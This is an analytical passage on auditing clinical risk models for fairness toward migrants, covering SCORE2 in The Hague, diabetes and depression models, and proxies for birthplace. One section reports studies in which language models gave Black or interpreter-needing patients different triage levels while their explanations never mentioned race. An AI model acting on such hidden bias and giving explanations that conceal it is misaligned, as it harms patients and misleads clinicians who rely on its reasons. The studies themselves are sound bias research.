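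That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The estimated gap in outcomes more than halved, and a test on 292 children may have been too small to confirm it. The values are also debatable, because Anderson and colleagues based them on medical charges, such as $900 for an emergency visit and $23.67 for inserting the catheter, and left out pain and kidney damage. They also adjusted the formula so that the tree's options would have equal value at a risk of 2%, the threshold UTICalc already used.

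The main weakness of the decision-theoretic view is that anyone who disagrees about how much weight to give a missed infection can reject the whole calculation. The other criteria have the same problem, since someone who asks only for equal false negative rates has implicitly given an unnecessary catheter no weight. Net benefit at least makes the assumption visible, so a critic can change it and redo the sum. Matos and colleagues recommend subgroup net benefit when there is a clear clinical rationale for it, and advise against equalised odds. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarises a 2022 study in which Pfohl and colleagues found that building fairness criteria into a model's training typically didn't increase net benefit. They recommend adjusting the thresholds afterwards instead.

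### One diabetes test, judged by every criterion

*Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023) sets the total cost of a diabetes test, including the patient's time, at 1 and the benefit of finding a case at 70. Testing someone with risk p therefore gains 70p − 1 on average, which is positive when p is above about 1.4%. The paper rounds this threshold to 1.5%.

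Suppose a calibrated model uses birthplace and other predictors to sort people into two risk levels, 1% and 6%, and a clinic offers the test to everyone at 6%.

| | Native-born | Foreign-born |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 1% risk | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| People with a 6% risk | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| People with diabetes | 300 | 400 |
| Selection rate | 40% | 60% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 10% |
| False positive rate | 39% | 59% |
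| Positive predictive value | 6% | 6% |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.66 |

The model is calibrated within both groups but fails every other criterion on the list. It is unfair to native-born people if judged by missed cases, and to foreign-born people if judged by false alarms. Even Petersen and colleagues' second test gives a gap of 0.05, although two people with the same predicted risk always have the same real risk. That gap comes entirely from the different mix of people in each group.

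The clinic could equalise the false negative rates at 20% by withholding the test from 667 foreign-born people with a 6% risk, which would miss 40 more cases. It could instead equalise them at 10% by testing 3,000 native-born people with a 1% risk, which would find 30 more cases. At Coots and colleagues' values, finding those 30 cases is worth 2,100 tests, fewer than the 3,000 it would take. Someone who thinks the extra tests are worthwhile must value finding a case at 100 tests or more. They are disagreeing about the threshold, which at that value should be 1% or lower, so that everyone in both groups gets the test.

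Even after those 3,000 extra tests, the clinic would still not meet equalised odds, because the native-born false positive rate would be 69%. Equal selection rates would be worse. If the clinic tested 5,000 people in each group, it would shift 1,000 tests from foreign-born people with a 6% risk to native-born people with a 1% risk, and it would find 50 fewer cases with the same number of tests.

Net benefit favours the original plan, since each test at a 6% risk gains 3.2 and each test at a 1% risk loses 0.3. Paulus and Kent would probably agree if there are enough tests for everyone above the threshold, because the decision is then non-polar and nobody benefits from an inaccurate prediction.

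Coots and colleagues used data on about 18,000 American adults and compared racial and ethnic groups because the debate has focused on them. A model based only on age and body mass index was badly calibrated. Asian patients with a predicted risk of 1% had diabetes about 2% of the time, so the model wrongly advised some of them against a test. Adding race and ethnicity fixed the calibration, but the average gain per person was worth only 0.015 of the cost of a test, or about $1.50 if a test costs $100. For Asian patients it was 0.077. Most people got the same advice from both models, including 84% of Asian patients and 97% of Black patients. Those whose advice changed were near the risk threshold for testing, where being tested makes little difference to expected benefit. Testing someone with a 2% risk, for instance, gains 0.4 of the cost of a test.

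So a large error in calibration may do little harm when tests are plentiful, but it matters more when they are scarce. If there were only enough tests for the half of Americans at highest risk, the threshold would rise to about 6%, and Coots and colleagues estimate that including race and ethnicity would then benefit minority patients roughly ten times as much. But scarcity also makes the decision polar, so the variable is most useful when Paulus and Kent's objection to it is strongest. Suppose two women give the same answers except for their birthplace, and their predicted risks are 5% for the native-born woman and 7% for the foreign-born one. Both get the test at a threshold of 1.5%, but at 6% the native-born woman misses out because of where she was born.

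## What audits by country of birth or origin have found

Calculating any of these criteria for migrants requires predictions, outcomes and origins for the same people. The Amsterdam comparison of heart charts had no outcome data, but researchers in The Hague had all three.

### SCORE2 in The Hague

SCORE2, one of the chart families in the Amsterdam comparison, predicts first heart attacks, strokes and deaths from cardiovascular disease without using origin or income. It has four versions, for European countries with low, moderate, high and very high rates of the disease, and the low-risk version is meant for the Netherlands. In *SCORE2 cardiovascular risk prediction models in an ethnic and socioeconomic diverse population*, Kist, Vos and colleagues (2023) tested it on about 155,000 people aged 40 to 70 in the region of The Hague. They linked GP and hospital records to national data on origin,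 household income and deaths, and left out people who already had cardiovascular disease or diabetes.

The low-risk version predicted 5,495 events, but 6,966 occurred, an observed/expected ratio of 1.27. The shortfall was much larger for some groups than for others:

| Origin | People | Events | Ratio, men | Ratio, women | C-statistic, men | C-statistic, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 97,677 | 4,790 | 1.21 | 1.15 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
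| Surinamese | 9,635 | 537 | 1.92 | 1.86 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| All others | 47,701 | 1,639 | 1.40 | 1.20 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

Suppose a Surinamese man and a Dutch man, both aged 55, each have a predicted risk of 6%. If the ratios hold at every level of risk, the Dutch man's real risk is about 7% and the Surinamese man's is 11.5%. European guidelines recommend treatment at that age from 10%, so the Surinamese man should be treated, but the chart puts him well below the threshold. The chart is also slightly worse at ranking Surinamese men by risk than at ranking Dutch men, and a correction factor wouldn't fix that.

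The published intervals look too narrow. Kist and colleagues give 1.89 to 1.95 for Surinamese men, but that group had only 300 events, and chance variation in a count of 300 alone produces an interval of about 1.7 to 2.1. The gap between Surinamese and Dutch men is still far too wide to be due to chance.

Missing data are a bigger worry. Half the patients had no record of smoking, and the researchers counted them as non-smokers. This makes the predictions too low, and the ratios too high, for any group that includes many unrecorded smokers. It may explain part of the general shortfall in the predictions, but it could explain the difference between 1.21 and 1.92 only if smoking was recorded very differently for Dutch and Surinamese patients.

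### Does origin stand for income?

If "Surinamese" were only a proxy for low income, Surinamese and Dutch men with similar incomes would have similar ratios. Kist and colleagues divided people into fifths by household income, using cut-offs for the whole Dutch population.

| | Poorest fifth | Richest fifth | All incomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch men | 1.45 | 1.09 | 1.21 |
| Surinamese men | 2.53 | 1.88 | 1.92 |
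| All men | 1.54 | 1.17 | 1.30 |

The ratio for Surinamese men is about 1.7 times that for Dutch men in both the poorest and the richest fifth, and 1.6 times when all incomes are combined. Comparing men with similar incomes therefore doesn't shrink the gap. Income also matters separately from origin. The model underestimates risk for poor Dutch men by more than it does on average for men in the "all others" group, and adding only origin to the model would not correct this.

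The pattern is different for women. The ratio for Surinamese women was 2.05 in the poorest fifth and 1.08 in the richest, compared with 1.64 and 0.94 for all women. Most of the gap between Surinamese women and women overall seems to disappear in the richest fifth.

These combined figures are imprecise. Kist and colleagues set a minimum of 200 events per subgroup, but the 300 events among Surinamese men are split across five income groups, which can't all reach that minimum. With about 60 events per group, the uncertainty interval is roughly 1.9 to 3.2 for a ratio of 2.53 and 1.4 to 2.4 for a ratio of 1.88. The comparison between Surinamese and Dutch men still holds with this uncertainty, but the income gradient among Surinamese men might not.

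The remaining gap doesn't have to be genetic either, because household income doesn't capture a poor childhood, education or savings. Ancestry may still plausibly explain part of it, because 76% of Surinamese people in the region are of South Asian descent and 13% are of African Caribbean descent. If the African Caribbean men had the same ratio as Dutch men, the ratio for the other Surinamese men would have to be about 2.0. A correction for "born in Suriname" would then be slightly too small for most Surinamese men and far too large for the African Caribbean minority.

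For people of other origins, income may account for more of the underprediction. Kist and colleagues found about as much underprediction among the poorest people in the "all others" group as among the poorest Dutch people. *Socioeconomic status and migration background as predictors* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a model of complications from chest infections. Adding socioeconomic status lowered the AIC, a measure of fit in which lower is better, by 65 points, and then adding migration background lowered it by another 14. The AUROC was 0.78 for all three versions of the model.

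*Refocusing algorithmic fairness on feature-level bias* (2026), which used Dutch health records, found no statistically significant direct link between migration background and hospital admission. It's hard to conclude much from this, because the records didn't show who had good access to care, so admissions may not reflect how ill people were. The measure of socioeconomic status also left out education and, oddly, its lowest group had a weaker link with admission than its middle group.

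### Who would get treatment

Kist and colleagues also estimated what would happen if doctors used a higher-risk version of SCORE2 for the groups whose risk the Dutch version underestimates. The share qualifying for treatment would rise from 10% to 17% of men and from 2% to 5% of women. That would be roughly 5,200 more men and 2,400 more women in this population.

The study included only 4,143 Surinamese men, so many of the additional men must be Dutch or have other origins.

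Using a different version of SCORE2 doesn't fully solve the problem for Surinamese men either. Even the version for high-risk countries had a ratio of 1.45 for them and 1.21 for Surinamese women. For the population as a whole, the moderate-risk version was almost exactly right, at 1.02 for both sexes. So the low-risk version is wrong for the region in general, and SCORE2 has a separate error specific to Surinamese patients.

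Most of the 7,600 additional people would not have gone on to have a heart attack or stroke. Some would have, and treatment might have prevented it. The audit gives no false negative or false positive rates, so readers can't weigh the events prevented against the unnecessary treatment. The researchers also picked the best-fitting versions and estimated their effect in the same data, so the versions would probably fit a little less well elsewhere.

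### A depression model with migrant background as a predictor

Unlike SCORE2, the depression model that Petersen and colleagues examined uses origin. They trained a gradient boosting model on national register data from 2000 to 2018 to predict which people aged 15 and over would be diagnosed with major depression. The predictors were all social and demographic, including age, income, education, civil status, changes of address and "heritage", which has three values: immigrant, child of immigrants and non-immigrant.

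The researchers then checked the model in every group defined by up to three characteristics, such as immigrant women with low incomes, that had at least 2,000 people in the test data. Across these 886 overlapping groups, the AUROC ranged from about 0.6 to 0.75.

Chance alone would produce some spread across 886 groups. In a group of 2,000, it moves the AUROC by about 0.02 either way, and the most extreme group might be off by 0.04. A model with a true AUROC of 0.7 in every group could therefore produce results from 0.66 to 0.74. The lowest observed AUROC was well below 0.66.

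But a low AUROC in one of these groups doesn't necessarily mean that the model is unfair to its members, because the characteristics that define the groups are also predictors. Among immigrant women in the same income quartile, sex, heritage and income no longer help to distinguish one woman's risk from another's, which leaves the model with fewer useful predictors. This could explain much of the spread in AUROC. And because the range covers combinations of eight characteristics, it doesn't show how well the model works for immigrants as a whole.

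The researchers selected about equal numbers of people with and without a depression diagnosis, so the model was very well calibrated overall only for this artificial population. If 2% of the general population receive the diagnosis in a year, a predicted risk of 80% corresponds to an actual risk of about 7.5%. The label is also a doctor's diagnosis, so it may miss more cases among immigrants.

### Diabetes in Ontario

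*Diabetes Mellitus Forecasting Using Population Health Data in Ontario, Canada* (Ravaut, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2019) reports results for individual countries. The model used laboratory results, insurance claims, prescriptions, country of origin and hundreds of other variables to predict diabetes a year ahead. It was trained on 126,547 people and tested on 19,824, just over half of whom had diabetes. The published table gives no intervals, so the ones below are approximations that assume the same share of people had diabetes in every group.

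| Country of origin | People tested | AUROC | Approximate interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 18,144 | 0.796 | 0.79–0.80 |
| India | 519 | 0.819 | 0.78–0.85 |
| China | 374 | 0.849 | 0.81–0.89 |
| Philippines | 353 | 0.754 | 0.70–0.80 |
| Pakistan | 233 | 0.750 | 0.69–0.81 |
| Sri Lanka | 201 | 0.675 | 0.60–0.75 |

Ravaut and colleagues conclude that the model "generalizes well" across countries of origin. That's fair for India, and the results for Pakistan and the Philippines could be due to chance. The conclusion is hard to defend for Sri Lanka, because even the top of its interval is below the Canadian figure. Testing five countries makes a difference this large only slightly more likely to occur by chance. The table doesn't show what caused the difference. The data lacked body mass index, and the researchers suspect this hurt predictions for younger adults, but nobody has checked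 whether it matters more for people from Sri Lanka.

The row for Canada probably includes people born in countries without their own row, such as Jamaica, Italy or Iran. The six rows add up to 19,824, the entire test set, although the researchers count more than 100 countries of birth in their data, and only the Canada row has room for the rest. If it does include them, the comparison is between five countries and everybody else, and the table would not show a problem affecting people from any one of the other countries.

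The study also reports no calibration by country, so even the high AUROC for China doesn't show that the predicted risks were right.

### Error rates in 26 groups

The closest evidence on false negative and false positive rates comes from a Boston hospital and uses patients' self-reported race or origin, not their birthplace. In *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) studied 418,000 visits to the hospital's emergency department. Patients could choose a broad category, such as Asian, or a specific one, such as Korean. The researchers compared four broad categories with 26 finer groups, many of which are nationalities.

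They tested two established scores based on age and vital signs, and trained three new models to predict whether a patient would be admitted, would die or need intensive care, or would return within 72 hours. For hospital admission, every broad category contained at least one group whose false negative rate differed significantly from the category's overall rate, and at least one whose false positive rate did. For death or intensive care, false positive rates differed within all four categories, but false negative rates differed significantly only among White patients. These outcomes followed 6% of visits, so the smaller categories had few cases to compare.

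Movva and colleagues compared how much performance varied between the four broad categories with how much it varied, on average, between the groups inside each one. The variation inside the categories was larger in nine of the 12 comparisons, which covered three outcomes and four measures, and was sometimes more than twice as large. Small groups give noisier results, which could have produced this pattern by itself, but the pattern remained when the researchers shrank the broad categories to a similar size and repeated the analysis.

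For example, doctors admitted Brazilian patients, whom the hospital counts as White, less often than White patients in general, and the model made more false negatives and fewer false positives among them. Movva and colleagues attribute this to the model underestimating their risk, but a lower base rate can produce the same pattern in a perfectly calibrated model. Calibration error did vary between the 26 groups, so base rates may not fully explain the pattern. The label is also wrong if doctors admit Brazilians less often than equally ill patients, perhaps because of language or insurance.

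The relationship between predictors and outcomes also varied. Nurses at the hospital give each patient a triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. In three of the four broad categories, the same level corresponded to a different risk of death or intensive care for different groups. A model that gives the triage level the same weight for everybody will therefore misestimate the risk for some groups.

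These groups correspond only loosely to birthplace, and 92% of White patients chose only "White". Black patients who chose a specific group, such as Cape Verdean, had fewer chronic illnesses than those who chose only "Black", and the researchers suspect that more of them were immigrants. That would fit the healthy migrant effect, but the records don't include birthplace, which would be needed to check.

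Audits by language have produced one clear result. *Prediction of Oswestry Disability Index and Numeric Rating Scale scores after lumbar spine surgery* (2026) tested Norwegian models that predict how disabled patients will be after back surgery, on a scale from 0 to 100. On average, the models underestimated the improvement of patients whose first language wasn't Norwegian by 1.9 points after surgery for a slipped disc and by 4.3 points after surgery for a narrowed spinal canal. They overestimated native speakers' improvement by an average of 1.3 and 0.3 points. An error of 4 points is small for one patient, but it is systematic, and a surgeon might use the prediction to decide whether an operation is worthwhile.

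Audits by race and education have examined error rates more thoroughly than audits by birthplace, and their method would also work for birthplace. *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening* (2025) set one model's threshold so that 90% of people without cancer tested negative, and found lower sensitivity for Black Americans than for White Americans. All three models in the study produced more false positives among people who hadn't finished high school. The researchers then checked whether clinical differences could explain each gap. For one model, the patients' ages and the size of their lung nodules explained the extra false positives.

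### Small groups

The Hague data include 1,980 Moroccan women, of whom 22 had a cardiovascular event. If SCORE2 had put 7 of those 22 below the treatment threshold, its false negative rate would be 32%, with an interval from about 14% to 55%. That interval is too wide to show whether SCORE2 performs very well or very badly in this group. Estimating the rate to within five percentage points would require more than 300 events, or about 30,000 Moroccan women at the same event rate.

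Kist and colleagues dealt with this by merging groups into an "all others" category, which includes people of Moroccan, Turkish, Antillean, German, British and Indonesian origin. Among the men in this category, 9.1% of those of German origin had an event, compared with 3.6% of those of Moroccan origin. Differences in age and follow-up could explain much of that gap, but the category's single ratio of 1.40 is a poor guide to the ratio for any one group, which for Moroccan men could be 0.9 or 1.9.

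Merged groups can also produce false alarms. *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models and its impact on patient safety* (Ahmed, 2026), a review, describes an audit by race of models that predict readmission after bowel cancer surgery. Only the "Other" group failed the audit's main fairness test. It made up less than 6% of the 112,077 patients and may have included people whose race was recorded wrongly. Such a finding is hard to act on because "Other" combines patients of different races.

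When a group has few cases, ordinary technical choices can affect the results more than the model does. *Real world deployment of a pancreatic cancer risk model* (2026) compared three ways of filling in missing values. When doctors screened the 1% of patients at highest risk, the model found 33%, 14% or 29% of the cancers among Asian and Pacific Islander patients, depending on the method. The group had only 21 cancers, so these percentages represent seven, three and six patients.

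Petersen and colleagues had the same problem when they applied their method to a second dataset, on reoffending among 4,652 young people in Catalonia. They grouped the young people by area of origin, sex, age and province, and accepted groups with as few as 100 people in the test data. The intervals were so wide that the researchers could conclude almost nothing about whether the model was fair. They argue that a small group's share of the test data deserves as much attention as its share of the training data, which developers usually worry about. A clinic with few Ghanaian patients could pool its data with other hospitals, or test on several years of data at once, though the model's performance may change over those years.

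### Missing birthplaces and missing audits

Many health systems can't do an audit by birthplace because they don't know where their patients were born. They could search patients' notes for clues. *Comparing regular expression and machine learning approaches to predict immigrant status from primary care electronic medical record data in Ontario, Canada* (2026) tested a search for key terms and codes. When the search labelled someone an immigrant, it was right 97% of the time, but it found only 5.2% of immigrants. A machine-learning model did better but also missed many. A review of some errors suggested that the missed patients' records didn't mention migration.

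An audit based on such a search would be nearly useless. Of 300 immigrants among 1,000 patients, it would identify about 16. The other 284 would end up in the comparison group and make up 29% of it, which would shrink any measured difference between immigrants and others. The 16 would also be unusual, since their doctors had a reason to write down where they came from.

Even where the data exist, researchers often don't use them. Rountree, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models Used for Precision Health*, reviewed 45 highly cited papers on models for cardiovascular disease and COVID-19. None reported a fairness metric, such as a comparison of false negative rates, though some compared AUROCs between sexes or races. The COVID-19 papers did no better, although the reviewers had expected them to because fairness metrics were already well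 known by then. The review covers only prominent papers on two diseases, and practice may have improved since 2023, when its coverage ended.

Ahmed cites a review in which 67% of studies of racial bias in clinical machine learning concluded that bias was present. This figure is not a reliable estimate of the share of clinical models that are biased, because researchers tend to study bias where they suspect it, and the studies used different metrics, so a model could fail in one and pass in another. Mahamadou and colleagues' review showed that audits by region or nationality are much rarer than audits by race.

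### Changing one word

Large language models can answer questions about a written case, so researchers can test them differently. They give a model the same case twice, with one demographic word changed, and compare the answers. This doesn't require outcome data or large groups, because each case is compared with an altered copy of itself.

*Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tested five families of models that a hospital could run on its own computers. The models chose a triage level from 1 to 5 for patients in 120 real emergency department visits. Changing the patient's race from "White" to "Black" changed the level in 6% to 11% of answers, usually to a more urgent one. One model, Qwen3, gave the Black version a more urgent level in 80 answers and the White version a more urgent level in 25.

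Some of these changes are noise, because the models were set to vary their answers slightly each time. Noise should change answers equally often in both directions. If all 25 changes in favour of the White version were noise, about 25 of the 80 changes in the other direction would be too. The word itself would then account for the remaining 55 changes out of 1,440 answers, or about 4%.

Wang and colleagues tested whether a team of models would correct the error. They had five copies of a model answer separately, read some of each other's answers, revise their own and then agree on a level. They did this with five models and four ways of sharing answers, repeating each combination three times, for a total of 60 runs. The Black version was assigned a more urgent level on average in 57 runs, and the other three showed no difference. The average gap in each set-up was between 0.02 and 0.07 of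 a level, equivalent to moving two to seven patients in every hundred up by one level. The runs aren't independent of each other, because they all used the same 120 cases from one hospital.

Telling the models to be fair at the final step barely changed the gap. Deleting every mention of race from their input at that step also had little effect. By then, race had already affected the triage levels the copies had proposed. Asking each copy to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of 20 set-ups. Removing race from the original case worked, but only because it made the two versions of the case identical.

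When the researchers repeated part of the experiment and asked the models to explain their answers, the two versions of a patient got different levels in 62 pairs. None of the 1,983 explanations for those levels mentioned race. Accuracy was nearly the same for both versions, so every model would have passed an audit that compared only accuracy.

Tests with other labels have found differences in the same direction. *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025) varied race and sex together. GPT-4o-mini, an old, small commercial model, gave Native Hawaiian women an average level of 2.38 and White men 3.05. Asking models to reason step by step reduced the differences.

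Language is closer to migration than race is. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, added one phrase at a time to 352 records of children in an emergency department. One phrase said that the family needed an interpreter and another that they spoke English. The instructions told the models to ignore language. These are the results for two versions of one model, compared with its answer when no phrase was added:

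| Model and added phrase | Less urgent | More urgent | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, English | 14.2% | 4.8% | 81.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, interpreter | 8.8% | 17.1% | 74.1% |
| After extra training on triage, English | 4.6% | 1.7% | 93.8% |
| After extra training on triage, interpreter | 3.7% | 1.7% | 94.6% |

Stating that a family speaks English changed the original model's answer for almost one child in five, so much of what looks like bias is sensitivity to any added text. The difference between the effects of the English and interpreter phrases is a better measure. The original model's answers became less urgent on balance with "English" and more urgent with "interpreter". After extra training on triage cases, there was almost no difference between the two. The retrained model still responded to some added text, because it always chose a more urgent level when the researchers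 added that a child was having a seizure.

In this table, "less urgent" means less urgent than the model's first answer, which may have been wrong. The percentages are therefore not false negative rates, and a shift towards urgency could be a correction.

*Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) reports that a commercial language model gave systematically different triage advice depending on the language of the question, although the clinical facts were the same. The paper attributes this to the model inferring from the language where the patient lives and what care is available there. That inference would be wrong for a woman in Toronto who describes her chest pain in Tagalog.

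*CLINIC* (2025), a set of tests for medical language models in several languages, applies the method to nationality. Its instructions call for at least two versions of a neutral medical scenario that differ only in the patient's nationality, for example Indian and American. Nationality is closer to country of birth than race is, though a person's nationality and country of birth can differ.

Word-swap tests and group audits can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. SCORE2 would pass any swap test for origin because it never uses origin, yet about twice as many Surinamese men had an event as it predicted. A swap test shows whether changing a word changes the answer. It's reasonable to say that race shouldn't change the answer in triage, but birthplace sometimes should. If a patient has had a cough and night sweats for a month, "born in the Philippines" is a good reason to test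 for tuberculosis sooner, and a model that gave the same advice with "born in Canada" would fail to use relevant information. Before auditors can judge the result of a birthplace swap, they have to decide, case by case, how much the answer should change.

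## What happens when country of birth is left out

A model that doesn't use country of birth can still make predictions that vary with it, because language, surname, neighbourhood and even blood oxygen readings are partly correlated with where patients were born. If these variables don't capture the differences in risk linked to birthplace, the model may get migrants' risk wrong.

### Working out where a patient was born

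Under Californian guidelines, doctors should test patients for latent tuberculosis if they were born in a country where the disease is common, but doctors often don't know where their patients were born. Fischer and colleagues had a recorded birthplace for only 27% of their 7.5 million patients in Southern California, so they used those records to build a logistic regression that predicts it for the rest. They defined the high-tuberculosis group broadly, as anyone born outside the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and northern or western Europe.

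| Predictors | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Need for an interpreter | 0.64 |
| Share of the neighbourhood born abroad | 0.66 |
| Preferred language | 0.68 |
| Race or ethnicity | 0.77 |
| All four | 0.86 |
| All except interpreter need | 0.85 |
| The same three, tested in Northern California | 0.87 |

The predictors overlap so much that dropping interpreter need barely reduced the model's performance. Removing one proxy for country of birth may therefore achieve little while the others remain.

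The model reconstructs country of birth better for groups than for individuals. At a threshold that flags 24% of patients, about the share born in these countries, it identified 65% of the patients born there, and a third of those it flagged were born elsewhere. Asking patients where they were born works better than inferring it. Among patients with a known birthplace, the strictest version of the model would have identified 69% of those who had tuberculosis, compared with 78% for recorded birthplace and 38% for language alone. Finding one latent infection took 7.1 tests with the model, 4.2 with recorded birthplace and 16.8 under the health systems' existing criteria.

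Race was the strongest single predictor because migration to California has differed so much by race. Of the Asian patients with a recorded birthplace, 62% were born in a high-tuberculosis country, compared with 35% of Hispanic, 7% of White and 4% of Black patients. A tuberculosis model that used race but not birthplace would overestimate risk for the 80,000 Asian patients born in low-tuberculosis countries, mostly the US, because it would group them with Asian immigrants at higher risk. It would underestimate risk for an immigrant from Ukraine recorded as White, because few White patients were born in high-tuberculosis countries.

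Surnames also help predict country of birth. In *Disaggregating Latino nativity in equity research using electronic health records*, Marino, Fankhauser and colleagues (2023) combined surnames with medical records and neighbourhood data for 19,985 Latino children at 456 American community health centres. Their model separated children born abroad from those born in the US with an AUROC of 0.90. For individual countries, the AUROC was 0.89 for Mexico, 0.95 for Guatemala and 0.99 for Cuba.

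Even a model that scores 0.99 could be wrong about most of the children it flags as Cuban-born, because only about 160 of the children were born in Cuba. It might find 95% of them and wrongly flag 5% of the others, which would mean flagging about 150 Cuban-born children and 990 born elsewhere. Marino and colleagues wanted to break up the category "Latino" for research on health inequality, but an organisation that had promised not to ask about birthplace could use the same method to guess it.

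The evidence on vital signs concerns race rather than country of birth. In *AI learns racial information from the values of vital signs*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues matched 844 Black intensive care patients with 844 White ones by age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness. Their best model distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of 0.74, using only six vital signs. Most of the information came from pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, so skin colour affects their readings. Those readings alone gave an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.60 for oxygen measured directly in arterial blood.

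The patients weren't perfectly matched on age. The median was 60 for Black patients and 65 for White patients, so the model may have partly detected age rather than race. An AUROC of 0.74 is also too low to identify anyone's race reliably. But hospitals won't stop measuring blood oxygen to keep race out of a model. The same readings might help predict country of birth in Sweden, where most people with dark skin have a migrant background, but much less so in the US, where most Black people were born in the country.

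### Which migrants the proxies miss

All these researchers were trying to infer country of birth from other data, whereas a disease model does so only as far as it improves the model's predictions. Some migrants benefit from this much more than others.

Suppose a disease affects 10% of native-born patients and 20% of foreign-born patients. A clinic has 10,000 patients, 2,000 of them foreign-born, and birthplace is the only thing that distinguishes high-risk patients from low-risk ones. A model without birthplace gives everyone the average risk of 12%. If the clinic treats patients at a predicted risk of 15% or more, it treats nobody, even though the foreign-born patients have a risk of 20%.

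The developers then add a flag for patients who need an interpreter, which applies to 70% of the foreign-born and 1% of the native-born. The flag helps predict the disease only because it is correlated with birthplace.

| | Patients | Real risk | Predicted, no flag | Predicted, with flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign-born, needs an interpreter | 1,400 | 20% | 12% | 19.5% |
| Foreign-born, doesn't need one | 600 | 20% | 12% | 10.7% |
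| Native-born, needs an interpreter | 80 | 10% | 12% | 19.5% |
| Native-born, doesn't need one | 7,920 | 10% | 12% | 10.7% |

The clinic now treats 1,480 patients, 1,400 of them foreign-born, so the flag has restored most of the information the developers left out. It misses the 600 foreign-born patients who speak the local language. Their predicted risk has dropped from 12% to 10.7%, further below their real risk of 20%. The clinic also treats 80 native-born people whose risk is below the threshold, some of whom may be deaf and need a sign language interpreter.

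This would barely change standard performance measures. The AUROC is 0.58 with birthplace as a predictor and 0.55 with the interpreter flag instead. Many developers would accept that loss, although the substitution changes the treatment of 680 people. They might also conclude from the flag's large weight that language barriers cause the disease. If they put birthplace back in, the flag's weight would fall to zero.

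The 70% in the example is higher than the figure in Fischer and colleagues' data, where 30% of patients born in high-tuberculosis countries needed an interpreter, compared with 1.5% of other patients. With those figures, the clinic would miss 1,400 of its 2,000 foreign-born patients instead of 600.

A better reconstruction would miss fewer foreign-born patients but wrongly flag more native-born ones. At the threshold that found 65% of the people born in high-tuberculosis countries, Fischer and colleagues' full model also flagged 11% of everyone else. With a flag that accurate, the clinic would give flagged patients a predicted risk of 16%, just enough for treatment. It would treat 1,300 foreign-born patients, along with 880 native-born patients whose real risk is only 10%. In California, many of those 880 would probably be US-born Latino or Asian patients, because the reconstruction relies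 heavily on race.

A proxy can also stop working without warning. If the clinic hires bilingual doctors and half of the 1,400 flagged foreign-born patients stop asking for an interpreter, 700 people will drop below the treatment threshold even though their health hasn't changed.

### Models with and without birthplace

Few studies remove only birthplace from a model. Mustafa, Kalafat and colleagues (2025) did so in *Prediction of hypertension and diabetes in twin pregnancy using machine learning model*, which used US birth records of 723,882 twin pregnancies to predict gestational diabetes (diabetes that begins during pregnancy). The condition occurred in 12.6% of women born abroad and 8.4% of women born in the US. But removing birthplace from a model that also used age, body mass index and race or ethnicity lowered the AUROC only from 0.674 to 0.671. The researchers left birthplace out of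 the final model.

Mustafa and colleagues report good calibration overall but give no figures by birthplace, which would reveal any problem. Gestational diabetes occurred in 9.2% of all women and 12.6% of women born abroad. The observed/expected ratio for women born abroad would be 1.37 (12.6 / 9.2) if the remaining predictors carried no information about birthplace, and 1 if they carried all of it. The true ratio is probably in between. Age and race must account for part of the difference, but women born abroad still had 39% higher odds of gestational diabetes after adjustment for these and other predictors.

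In the same records, women born abroad had 20% lower adjusted odds of high blood pressure disorders in pregnancy. The final model for those disorders uses neither birthplace nor race. An immigrant woman's predicted risk could therefore be too low for one complication and too high for the other.

A Swedish study shows that a small average improvement can come with a large difference for migrants. Anindya, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating social and cardiometabolic risk factors in predicting cardiometabolic multimorbidity*, followed 11,964 people aged 50 to 64, of whom 722 developed type 2 diabetes or heart disease or had a stroke within about three years. They compared a full model with one that left out birthplace (Swedish or foreign), education, money problems, urban or rural residence and the city of the examination. The full model had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.74 for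 the smaller model. At a false positive rate of 10%, the full model found 38% of cases and the smaller one 35%, a difference of about 20 people.

The predictions for some foreign-born participants were far from those for similar participants born in Sweden. For non-smoking men in their early sixties with high blood pressure, low "good" cholesterol and a waist under 102 cm, the full model predicted 30.5% (interval 22.6% to 39.7%) if they were foreign-born and 14.4% (12.0% to 17.2%) if they were born in Sweden. If 16% of such men are foreign-born, as in the whole study, a model with no information about birthplace would predict about 17% for all of them. That is close to the full model's prediction for the Swedish-born men, but little more than half its prediction for the foreign-born men.

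This profile fixes only seven of the model's 22 predictors, so some of the gap could come from the others, such as money problems. The foreign-born group is also very mixed. A fifth were from other Nordic countries, two fifths from elsewhere in Europe and two fifths from outside Europe, but the model gives a Norwegian the same increase as an Iraqi. In the Swedish model for people with bipolar disorder, being born abroad lowers the predicted risk. Anindya and colleagues' outcome includes diabetes, which may explain some of the difference, but developers can't assume that an effect found in one group of patients holds for another, even in the same country.

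Leaving out origin doesn't always produce a visible gap in error rates between groups. The hospital admission model in *Refocusing algorithmic fairness on feature-level bias* uses income and wealth but not migration background. It missed 33.3% of admissions among Dutch patients and 34.9% among patients with a non-Western background. The second group had only about 420 admissions in the test data, so chance could easily explain the difference. The two groups were also admitted at similar rates (9.8% and 9.1%), so the model ignored only a small difference in average risk by leaving out migration background.

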